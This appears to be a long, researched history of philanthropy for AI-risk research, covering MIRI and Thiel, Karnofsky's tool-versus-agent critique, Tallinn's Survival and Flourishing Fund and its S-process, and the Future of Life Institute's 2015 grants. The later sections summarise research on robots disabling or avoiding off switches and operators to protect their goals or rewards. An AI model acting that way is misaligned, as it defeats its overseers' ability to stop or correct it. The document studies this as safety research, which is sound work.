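Karnofsky examined the institute more seriously than any other outsider, after his readers had repeatedly asked GiveWell about it. He interviewed the staff in February 2011 and asked whether much more money would let them do much more. They said they had no immediate plans for that much money, although a project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. One idea that needed funding was a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects such as diet.

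Karnofsky wanted evidence that the team was unusually capable. He saw no patents or commercial products, and he doubted the relevance of its publications, which were in philosophy. He suggested that people with real insight into AI should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition. The staff replied that spreading general knowledge about how to build AI could bring the danger closer. This is a reasonable worry, but it also left outsiders without one of the few tests they could apply to the institute.

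They referred Karnofsky to Tallinn, and the two men argued by telephone and email that May. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the institute's work to the search for a cure for a terminal illness, when it makes sense to try anything that might help. Karnofsky thought it was too early for anyone to know what would help, and compared the research to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He suspected that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were too vague to apply to whatever people eventually built.

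Tallinn admitted that he knew little about the institute's research, and said that its most important contribution by far was to have pointed out the problem. He also thought it had enough money for what it was then doing. This view, from a major donor, is evidence against the claim that AI risk was neglected in the strict sense. The subject received almost no money, but in 2011 the main organisation working on it could not readily say how it would use more.

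Karnofsky (2012) set out his full objections in May of that year, arguing that the institute's plan was dangerous on its own terms. He imagined that the institute had designed an AI to pursue goals it believed to be good, and that a hundred of the world's most qualified people had checked the proof that the goals were safe. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent if someone then switched the AI on. The proof might contain a mistake, the definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might have a faulty picture of the world. By the institute's own reasoning, any one of these errors could be fatal, and nobody would have been able to test the theory first.

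Karnofsky thought the institute had ignored a safer approach, which was to build software he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the best action itself. He expected that programmers could build even a very intelligent machine as a tool, by having it report its conclusions without instructing it to act on them. People could then use it to help work out how to make an agent safe, which might make the institute's earlier theories irrelevant.

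Tallinn had already raised one difficulty with this in 2011. Someone could turn a powerful tool into an agent by connecting it to a trivial program that repeatedly asked it for the best next step towards some goal and then took that step. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, added in his reply to the critique that agents are useful, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might not. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument. He thought a team reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power would be unlikely to stop and apply the institute's safety theory, so the remedy for that danger was security. Muehlhauser's point shows that tools would not remove the danger, but given Karnofsky's answer, it is unclear how the institute's research would remove it either.

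In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky replied that calling a system a tool does not make its mathematics much easier to get right, and that a mistake in a very powerful tool would look much like a mistake in an agent. He accepted that there might be some difference in safety. The two sides ultimately disagreed about how future machines would work, and neither could test its view. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* quotes a similar conclusion that Karnofsky had reached after his exchange with Tallinn, that they differed more over philosophy and how people would use AI than over computer science.

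There was less to argue about in how the institute was run. Karnofsky wrote that it showed several signs of an ineffective organisation, and that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. Muehlhauser agreed with the complaints about past competence and also listed recent improvements. Yudkowsky claimed that these could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years, but Muehlhauser doubted it, since several of the changes had cost very little. He recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

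Yudkowsky then explained that he had lacked the ability to run the institute and had known it, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. The institute survived long enough to find Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in 2011, because, he wrote, "the funding was available nonetheless". A funder who demanded results would probably have closed the institute by 2010, before it improved. But Thiel's patience also allowed years of poor management, and no donor seems to have made money conditional on fixing it.

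Donations rose by about a third in 2013 despite the critique, when the institute gave up most of its public outreach to focus on mathematical research. Its spending nearly halved that year, partly because it no longer ran the Summit. It ended 2013 with enough in reserve for two and a half years at that rate, while it was running Thiel's $250,000 match. The reserve suggests that money was still not the main constraint, although the institute later hired staff and by 2015 was spending more than twice as much as in 2013. Karnofsky kept arguing with its leaders about strategy, and Open Philanthropy eventually became its largest donor.

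### What Thiel thought he was funding

Thiel explained his reasons publicly in December 2010, when he invited a couple of hundred wealthy guests to hear from eight organisations, including the Singularity Institute. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reported that he offered to match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per organisation. The others included groups that wanted to reverse ageing and to found independent cities at sea. Thiel said he wanted to support technologies that make the best things in the world dramatically better, rather than those that copy what already works. He thought anything truly new was bound to seem weird. Among these groups, the institute looked like another ambitious technology project, and Xconomy's account of the speech does not mention AI as a threat.

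The institute's tax returns would have supported this impression. From 2007 to 2009 they gave its mission as "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and from 2010 to 2012 as developing the theory and particulars of safe, self-improving AI. The mission for 2013 to 2015 began with ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, but still included building such a machine "as necessary". The institute's stated mission therefore allowed it to build the technology it feared throughout the ten years in which Thiel gave. The front page of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Form 990* (2025), its return for 2024, mentions only the positive impact. Thiel also had a commercial interest in AI, as an early investor in the AI company DeepMind.

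By 2025 Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty to stop all companies from racing to build superintelligence. In a lecture that September, according to recordings that the Washington Post obtained, Thiel described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave as examples "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, attributes the remark to Thiel's fear that people who promise safety from technology will end up creating a world government with the power to halt progress.

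Thiel's last match makes it unlikely that he had misunderstood the institute from the beginning. The 2013 appeal that carried his name was to raise money to hire Friendly AI researchers and hold workshops for them, and its list of achievements included a party for a book called *Our Final Invention*. He must have known by then that the institute expected AI to be dangerous. In 2025 he opposed a demand to stop building AI, but the institute had made no such demand in the mission statements it filed while he was funding it.

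His departure did the institute no visible financial harm. Donations rose to $2.3 million in 2016, the first full year without him.

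## Jaan Tallinn: seed money for institutes and delegated grantmaking

Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gave to many more organisations than Thiel did and eventually let other people choose most of them. He became interested in AI risk in 2009, when he read Yudkowsky's writing. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn 2020), a Fortune profile, instead traces his concern to his early investment in DeepMind. The earlier date is more plausible, because DeepMind was founded in 2010 and Tallinn was already matching gifts to the Singularity Institute by that December.

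In a comment under *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), Tallinn recalled that almost everyone who then knew anything about AI safety lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford. He found his collaborators in both places. He had told Karnofsky in 2011 that it made sense to try anything that might help, a view that gives a donor reason to back several groups at once. By 2020 he had given to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and co-founded two more organisations.

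Tallinn also gave to Faculty AI, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. He donated ether worth about $434,000 in January 2018 and bitcoin worth about $316,000 in March 2020 for work on bias, privacy and transparency in existing AI systems. He told Kahn that methods for explaining a medical AI's decisions might also make it safer to deploy a machine cleverer than people. DARPA's Explainable AI programme covered similar ground, so at least one early donor defined AI-risk research quite broadly. The donations also helped a business in which Tallinn's investment company held just under 9 percent of the shares.

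### Institutes inside universities

Private money for AI-risk research had reached a university before Tallinn had heard of the subject. In 2005 James Martin, who had made his fortune writing and consulting about computers, gave Oxford roughly $100 million for a school to study the problems of the coming century. One of the school's first institutes was the Future of Humanity Institute, led by Nick Bostrom. Only a small part of Martin's gift went to the institute, which also worked on engineered diseases and the ethics of altering human beings.

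In 2012 Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. Tallinn provided seed money. Being part of a respected university made it easier for the centre to approach funders who would have ignored a new charity with the same ideas.

In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that supports academic research, held a competition for new research centres and awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a second centre, on the future of intelligence, with Price as its director. This may be the best example of a small gift from Tallinn leading to a much larger one, although Price might have applied without it. But the Trust is itself a private endowed foundation of the kind Reich has in mind, so its grant is not an example of the public taking over a donor's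 experiment.

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, with Max Tegmark and others. As an independent charity, it could run campaigns and grant competitions without a university's permission.

The Oxford institute lacked that freedom. According to its closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In the statement, the institute blamed growing administrative difficulties with the faculty. Oxford never explained its decision in detail.

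The institute had enough donors. The grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn funds, includes $248,000 in the second half of 2020 for the institute's programme for young researchers, payable to Oxford. In the next round, Tallinn and Jed McCaleb gave $765,000 for collaboration with the institute and for its AI governance team, but all of this money went to a California charity that could spend it on their behalf. This arrangement probably softened the effects of the freeze, although the charity could not make Oxford renew contracts.

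Some of the work continued elsewhere. The governance team left Oxford and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, for which the fund recommended up to $826,000 in 2026. Bostrom's new organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, received $170,000 in 2024.

### Handing over the choice

The Californian charity was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which helps university research groups hire people and buy things when arranging this through a university would be slow. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded it. Tallinn gave BERI money to distribute to other organisations, a practice called regranting. In 2019 Critch set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn's support, using about $2 million of the money Tallinn had given BERI.

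The fund collects applications, arranges for people to assess them and passes their recommendations to donors, who pay for the grants. In its first two rounds, both in 2019, it recommended 20 grants worth $1.8 million. Many went to well-known organisations such as the forum LessWrong and the Cambridge centre. But more than a third of the money in the second round went to research on ageing, a meditation project, a group promoting new self-governing cities and a campaign for the legal rights of nature. Counting all the fund's grants as AI-risk research would therefore overstate the total.

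In January 2022 Tallinn also gave the computer scientist Scott Aaronson $200,000 to distribute to charities. Aaronson (2022) wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that he could choose them however he saw fit, though ideally with the survival of civilisation in mind. In 2023 Tallinn was the main funder of Lightspeed Grants, a scheme designed to make funding decisions quickly. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* explained that its evaluators, about five in number, were chosen for their general reasoning ability and for networks that included applicants and their referees.

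Regranting can also put several people between the donor and the work. In the second half of 2023 the fund recommended $564,000 of Tallinn's money for the Long-Term Future Fund, which has its own grantmakers. Tallinn chose the recommenders, they chose the Long-Term Future Fund, and its grantmakers chose which researchers to support. This draws on more people's knowledge, but makes it harder to tell whose judgement was at fault when a grant fails.

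### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described how its grantmaking method worked in a round with six assessors, known as recommenders. The fund calls this method the S-process, short for "simulation process".

Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar to each applicant would do at every level of funding. This estimate, called a marginal value function, usually slopes downwards because an organisation will pay for its most useful work first.

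A computer program then goes through the recommenders repeatedly, one at a time. Each time, it assigns a small amount ($1,000 in 2021) of the money that one recommender controls to whichever applicant that person values most, given what the applicant has already been assigned. The recommenders review the results, vote on which cases to discuss, and revise their estimates after the discussion. The program recalculates the grants until the last meeting, when the estimates become final.

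The donor makes similar estimates of how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct more money, and these estimates determine how much each recommender controls. In 2023 the donors could also adjust the final amounts.

In an invented example, Ruth and Sam recommend how to divide $600,000 among a research laboratory, a policy group and a training course. The program allocates $100,000 at a time to keep the arithmetic short. The table shows how much Ruth and Sam each value the first, second and third $100,000 for each applicant, on an arbitrary scale.

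| Applicant | Ruth's values | Sam's values |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 8, 6 | 3, 2, 0 |
| Policy group | 7, 5, 3 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Training course | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5 |

Suppose the donor trusts them equally, so each controls $300,000, and Ruth goes first. She gives her first $100,000 to the laboratory, and Sam gives his to the course. They do the same on their second turns, since Ruth values the laboratory's second $100,000 at 8 and Sam values the course's at 7. Ruth values another $100,000 for the laboratory at 6 and the first $100,000 for the policy group at 7, so on her third turn she funds the policy group. Sam would have funded it next, but now that it has $100,000, he values another $100,000 for it at only 4, so he gives his last $100,000 to the course. The laboratory ends up with $200,000, the policy group with $100,000 and the course with $300,000.

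If the donor trusts Ruth more and lets her direct $400,000 and Sam $200,000, Sam runs out of money after two turns. Ruth uses her extra turn to give the laboratory a third $100,000. The course still receives $200,000, although Ruth thinks it is almost worthless.

A committee that averaged its members' scores with equal weights would instead give each applicant $200,000, doubling the policy group's grant even though neither Ruth nor Sam likes that group best. The fund designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. This resembles Reich's hope that donors with different hunches will try different things, but here the variety comes from one donor's advisers. In 2025 the fund added an artificial recommender that averages everyone's estimates. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended that year, according to the Survival and Flourishing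 Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

The method rewards some forms of dishonesty. If Ruth pretends to have no interest in the policy group, she gives her last $100,000 to the laboratory and Sam pays for the policy group. She gets both grants she wants, and the course loses $100,000. The arithmetic does not prevent this, although recommenders see and discuss one another's estimates, which should discourage it.

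Applicants had an incentive to ask for too much. In 2021 the software's default setting, which recommenders could change, reduced the value of each additional dollar in a straight line to zero at the largest amount the applicant could use. If an organisation could use only $200,000, its last few thousand dollars counted as nearly worthless, and the program was unlikely to assign them. An organisation that needed $200,000 did better if it could describe a plausible use for $400,000, because if a recommender accepted that figure, the 200,000th dollar counted as half as valuable as the first.

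Most applicants first need a small advance payment approved by a "speculator", someone chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the fund. Only applicants with such a payment are guaranteed consideration. Recommenders can add other applications but rarely do. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95 percent of the applications assessed in past rounds had received an advance. Recommenders will therefore probably never consider an outsider whom no speculator finds promising.

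Some advances are large. In 2023, speculators had already awarded $885,000 to one training programme for AI safety researchers when the fund and Lightspeed Grants together recommended about $346,000 for it. The programme was due to receive the larger sum, $885,000.

### Conflicts of interest

The field is so small that many of the people best able to judge applicants work for an applicant or founded one. Critch, for example, co-developed the S-process, and in the first half of 2021 the fund recommended $898,000 of Tallinn's money for his research at Berkeley. In the same round, it recommended $1.2 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which he had co-founded.

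Under the fund's 2021 rules, recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start of a round, and the group voted on how to treat them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not otherwise take part in discussing it or direct money to it.

The ban has less effect than it seems to. Suppose Ruth runs the policy group and so cannot fund it. On her third turn she funds the laboratory instead, and Sam then gives the policy group $100,000. The policy group still receives as much as before, and the laboratory, which Ruth likes best, gains $100,000 that would otherwise have gone to the course.

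In the 2025 round, for example, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were among the six recommenders on the main panel. That panel recommended only $46,000 for the institute, which is consistent with both men staying out of the decision. A separate panel of three, set up to consider how AI affects human freedom, recommended another $1.56 million. The institute may well have deserved the money, most of which depended on it raising funds elsewhere, but two of its leaders were helping to decide on grants to other organisations in the same round.

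The fund discloses more than many private donors do, publishing its grants and the names of recommenders who agree to be identified. Recommenders can also publicly disown a grant. The 2025 list recorded two disagreements with a $667,000 grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. But three of that year's twelve recommenders were anonymous, and speculators can be anonymous too, so outsiders cannot check whether these people have connections with recipients.

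None of these rules binds Tallinn. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Tegmark's research group at MIT before the round was complete. The recommenders later valued the group's work at $223,000. Tegmark and Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which was the other donor in that round. The fund had already published a rule allowing donors to make grants the process did not endorse, and it disclosed this one. If Tallinn had needed approval from a foundation's trustees, they might have asked more questions about the grant.

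### A pledge tied to the price of ether

Tallinn keeps most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. He told Kahn that he gives it away directly because selling it first would mean paying capital gains tax. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), he made a public commitment for 2020 to 2024 linked to the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network.

For 2021, Tallinn had to give at least $14.4 million, which was 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year ($718.11). *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022) reports $22 million in grants, including $1.9 million to other grantmakers. In 2024, ether's lowest price was $2,100, which raised the minimum to $42 million. Tallinn reported $51 million in grants for that year, plus $2 million for administration and software.

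A published minimum gave recipients some protection against a donor losing interest. Basing it on the year's lowest ether price also made the promise easier to keep if the market crashed. But the minimum nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024 because ether became more expensive, regardless of how much more money researchers could use.

In late 2021 the fund struggled to find enough good projects. The recommenders had $9.6 million to direct, and any one of them deciding alone would have returned a substantial part of it. They placed nearly all of it only because they liked different projects. Much of the money went to organisations linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In April 2022 Tallinn noted that the S-process alone could not handle the amount he might have to give if ether held its price. By the definition of neglect used here, AI-risk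 research was hardly neglected at that point, although the recommenders may have overlooked good work outside their own circles.

Three years later Tallinn said the fund's money was "getting ridiculously contested". Many more organisations were asking for it, and the fund began offering some grants as matching pledges to push applicants to find other donors. A field can evidently go from lacking projects to lacking money within a few years, partly because earlier grants helped create the organisations that now need support.

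Other donors have since joined him. The fund's main round for 2026 totaled $63.64 million, more than double the upper end of its estimate, with money from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, received the most, $3.7 million including a matching pledge. Moskovitz provided most of this.

Lightcone had also helped build the fund's software, and in 2026 it launched its own platform on the same principles. *Lightcone Commons* describes how donors there split the cost of projects that several of them want to support. Tallinn tentatively offered $10 million for the first round if other donors matched it. Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money they direct, so they are paid for recommending grants but not for advising a donor to wait.

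## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants: an open competition paid for by Elon Musk

Thiel and Tallinn had mostly supported people who already worried about advanced AI. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded the year before, set out to reach academics who had never worked on the subject. It ran an open competition for grants with money from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

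### The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's gift

The institute began with a three-day conference in Puerto Rico, which 79 people attended and Tallinn paid for. Figures in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) imply that the institute spent only about $145,000 on conferences that year, mainly on this one.

The meeting produced two documents. One was an open letter, whose signatories argued that AI had become successful enough for researchers to start studying how to make it robust and beneficial, as well as more capable. More than 8,600 people signed it, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind.

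The other document set out research priorities and became the basis for the grants. In computer science, the institute wanted work on verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, for example that a delivery robot never exceeds walking pace. A robot that keeps to that pace but tramples flower beds on its way to the door has met its specification but still done something nobody wanted, which is a failure of validity.

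Musk attended the conference, and by 15 January he had promised $10 million for a research programme that the institute would run. He gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". But he was already an adviser to Tallinn's Cambridge centre, as the centre noted when it announced the gift (CSER, 2015), so the letter probably did more to persuade him that there were respectable scientists to fund than that the danger was real.

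### How the competition worked

The institute published its call for proposals on 22 January, offering about $6 million of Musk's money in a first round. Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of a few hundred words. Those who passed the first screening sent full proposals by 17 May, and the institute announced the winners on 1 July. Project grants were to be roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and grants for new research centres up to $1.5 million. Applicants did not need academic credentials or publications on the subject.

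In *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015), Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the grants, explained their purpose by comparing AI research to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer works on making the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it does not blow up. Most AI funding went to the first kind of work.

The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) that the competition was meant to "complement, not supplement, conventional funding", so suitable projects would generally be poor candidates for money from NSF, DARPA or a company. This requirement resembles Reich's discovery argument. It was hard to apply because nobody could be sure what governments would fund next. For example, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University won $200,000 to make AI systems explain their decisions, and DARPA invited proposals on explainable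 AI thirteen months later.

Sixteen reviewers took part. The institute kept its outside reviewers anonymous, as scientific funding agencies usually do. It said those in the first round were mostly professors, with some industry experts. A panel then ranked the full proposals and adjusted their budgets. Of the donors' methods described so far, this came closest to the expert scrutiny that Reich wants for foundations.

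Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. The 37 winning teams, about 12 percent of applicants, received between 6 and 7 percent of the money requested. The institute put the total awarded at $7.1 million, but the awards on its published list add up to $6.7 million, and its current archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

The average award on the published list was $181,000. The largest, $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre under Nick Bostrom, was more than a fifth of the total. Without it, the average was $145,000, so a typical award was about as much as the institute spent on conferences that year.

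### Why Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why Open Philanthropy, then still closely tied to GiveWell, added $1,186,000 to Musk's donation. Its staff read the first-round applications with the help of Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. This was also the field's first formal call for proposals, and they feared that talented academics who were turned away might lose interest in the subject.

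The terms of Musk's gift made the shortage worse. The institute had to spend the $6 million at $2 million a year for three years, but some applicants wanted money for only one or two years. If one-year projects had taken $500,000 of the first year's money, three-year projects would have used $1.5 million a year, leaving $1 million that the institute could not spend in that round. Open Philanthropy's money had no such limit. Howie Lempel, its programme officer, also helped to redesign the budgets of about ten projects, including by spreading short ones over a longer period.

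The gift also gave Open Philanthropy some influence. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. In a review about eighteen months into the projects, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute, or about $148,000 per additional project. Six of the eight had gone fairly well by then. The true number may be lower, since the panel might have funded some of the eight anyway by trimming other grants. Lempel thought the results justified the money but was less sure they justified the time he spent.

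Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute had led it to expect, and judged that its $1.186 million was enough to fund every proposal the panel rated among the strongest. By that standard, about $7 million covered most of the good work proposed in 2015, so the $105 million in requests is weak evidence that the field was badly neglected.

This probably understates what researchers could have used, because the institute had pushed budgets down. It told finalists by email that "keeping your budget low can improve your chance of acceptance", and that $100,000 projects would do much better than $250,000 ones. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds, and GiveWell suspected this was partly because the budgets were small for the work of writing a long proposal. It also thought the small budgets might help explain why the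 winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

The competition was open, but many of the people running it knew the applicants. Dewey came from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which shared the largest grant with Tallinn's Cambridge centre. He was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision and was a research associate at Bostrom's institute. Both proposals from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute won. Its former director, Luke Muehlhauser, worked for GiveWell by then, and his successor shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. GiveWell disclosed all this and judged that the panel had not favoured insiders. The version of GiveWell's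 account on Open Philanthropy's site omits the disclosures.

### What came of the grants

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, received $342,727, the largest award for a single research project. He wanted machines to learn what people value by watching them, because people are bad at writing down what they want. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, reports that Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that.

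Earlier researchers had developed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and works out what goal would explain the behaviour. Russell's group turned this into a game for two players, a person and a robot. Both succeed only if the person gets what she wants, but only she knows what that is. The group proved that her best strategy may differ from how she would act alone, because her actions also teach the robot what she wants.

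The group then used the game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The group showed that a robot unsure of its goal may have a reason to leave the switch alone.

In an invented example, a robot is deciding whether to throw away some old papers. It estimates a 60 percent chance that its owner would welcome this, with a benefit to her of 10, and a 40 percent chance that she would be upset, with a harm of 8. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8, or 2.8. If the robot first announces its plan and she can switch it off, she will do so whenever she wants to keep the papers. The bad outcome then counts as zero, and the expected value rises to 6.

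More generally, if *U* is the value of the action to her, acting at once is worth E[*U*] on average and waiting for her verdict is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less. A robot that is certain she wants the papers gone gains nothing by waiting, and loses if she might press the switch by mistake. The argument also depends on her judgement. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.4, and the robot would do better to act at once.

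Russell was already working on the problem before he received the grant. His textbook had discussed Friendly AI in 2009, and in an essay for the website Edge he had recommended research on matching machines' values to people's, with inverse reinforcement learning as one possible method. The grant probably helped him bring others to the subject. About 20 doctoral students took a course he ran in spring 2016, and the group kept meeting weekly afterward. That summer Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a centre at Berkeley under his leadership, about sixteen times his 2015 award.

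Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had also been studying AI for years. Its budget was only about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell, so even a share of $1.5 million was a large addition. Its *Annual Review 2016* reports that the institute grew by a third that year, though it had other donors too.

In one paper from this grant, Stuart Armstrong of the institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind also dealt with the off switch, in machines that learn by trial and error. If an operator keeps stopping a cleaning robot near the stairs, the robot may learn to avoid the stairs, or the operator, because interruptions reduce its reward. Their method makes the robot ignore the interruptions when it learns. Unlike Russell's approach, it does not require the robot to reason about what people want. The collaboration also suggests that interest in the subject had spread to a leading AI company.

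The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $250,000 for a project led by Benja Fallenstein. The project's best-known result was an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A machine designing its own successor might need such an algorithm because it could not check all of the successor's reasoning in advance. The institute would probably have done the work anyway, since it had proposed to continue its "preliminary efforts" and the grant, if spread over three years, covered about 5 percent of its 2015 spending.

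Owain Evans at Oxford won $227,212 to correct a weakness in inverse reinforcement learning, which usually assumes that people choose sensibly. If a dieter passes a bakery and is tempted into buying cake, a program that makes this assumption infers that he values cake more than his health. Evans and two colleagues built models that allow for ignorance, temptation and changes of mind. They presented some of this work in December 2015, three months after the grants began, so they had probably started it before receiving the money.

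Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, is a better example of a researcher changing direction. He received $200,000 to study how an AI system can act cautiously when it meets something its designers never anticipated. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he expected the grant to "launch work" on such surprises after decades in which researchers had studied only uncertainties they could list. Dietterich, Veloso (a past president of the same association) and Francesca Rossi (who led the field's main international conference body) gave the subject an academic standing that Thiel's funding had not.

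The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counts 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. These numbers show that the grantees were busy, but they are weak evidence of how useful the work was.

The open letter, the cheapest part of the programme, may have had more effect on governments than the grants did, though the evidence of its influence is modest. An NSF official contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to include similar language in one of its calls for research. White House reports on AI in 2016 also cited the institute's open letters.

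### Relabelled research

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) promised that the institute would not fund academics who were "fishing for money" by describing their existing work in the funder's terms, and would stop paying any it had funded by mistake. Full proposals had to explain how the project fitted into the applicant's current research and list all their other funding. Recipients also had to report every year before the institute renewed their grants.

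Despite these rules, Open Philanthropy was somewhat more worried after its review that researchers were presenting their work as AI safety when they would have done it anyway. It did not say which projects it had in mind, but the published results suggest where the difficulty lies.

André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 to extend KeYmaera, a program that checks mathematical proofs about machines such as cars and aircraft. He had already used it to analyse a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. In January 2016, less than five months into the grant period, he and Nathan Fulton presented a paper on a more reliable foundation for such proofs. The work could help make AI systems safer, but the institute's summary of the paper does not mention AI. Platzer had been open about building on his existing tool, but it is hard to see what the grant added to that paper.

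Even Russell's grant produced work outside the institute's rules, which excluded research aimed at making AI more capable. The institute's list of results for 2016 includes a paper by Russell and Aijun Bai on helping machines plan further ahead by grouping similar situations together. That method makes AI more capable, whether or not it was later used in safety research.

A competition based on expert review may have trouble avoiding grants for research that would have happened anyway. Reviewers reward applicants who have already shown that they can do the work, and those applicants are the most likely to continue it without a grant. The institute tried to correct for this by welcoming newcomers, but its criteria still included "the qualifications of the Principal Investigator".

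In Open Philanthropy's review of the grants, Dewey, who had joined its staff by then, thought four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. By his ratings, about a third of the grants clearly served their purpose. At least some of the six projects on policy and strategy might have gone ahead anyway, as might similar versions of eight projects from the effective altruism community. Dewey had little confidence in these ratings because nobody had examined the projects in depth, and he was judging a competition he had helped to run.

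### The end of the grants in 2018

The institute paid for three-year projects as a series of one-year grants because of the way its own funding worked. Recipients found this awkward, because universities often have to approve new posts in advance and it is hard to offer someone a three-year job with only one year's money.

The last of these grants ended on 31 August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015). A smaller second round began the next day. The institute noted in its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) that more funders had entered the field and that many of them focused on short-term problems. It therefore narrowed the new round to artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could outperform people at every intellectual task.

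| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | about 300 | 181 |
| Money requested | $105 million | $47 million |
| Awards | 37 | 10 |
| Total of listed awards | $6.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Share of applicants who won | 12% | 6% |
| Average award | $181,000 | $200,000 |

Only two of the 37 original project leaders, Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford, appear among the ten winners. The other 35 received no further money from this programme. In 2015 the institute had encouraged finalists to accept small budgets partly by raising the possibility of follow-up grants "in the near future". Russell had found a larger donor well before 2018. An academic whose project did not interest Open Philanthropy had fewer options, unless NSF or DARPA had started funding the subject in the meantime.

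In July 2015 the institute planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift on the most promising areas. The second round used half of that. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) describes both rounds as part of his original $10 million pledge. The awards listed for the two rounds total $8.7 million. After subtracting Open Philanthropy's contribution, about $7.5 million of this came from Musk, if the institute renewed every grant in full.

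The institute's accounts fit that estimate. It spent about $2.6 million on research grants in 2015 and $2.2 million on AI research in 2016, mostly first instalments to the 37 teams. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) implies another $2.3 million for 2018, most of it for the ten new teams. The lists of awards do not account for the last $2.5 million of the pledge, though some of it may have paid for running the competitions. By 2018 Musk had also given money to OpenAI, a laboratory trying to build the kind of machine that the second round of grants concerned.

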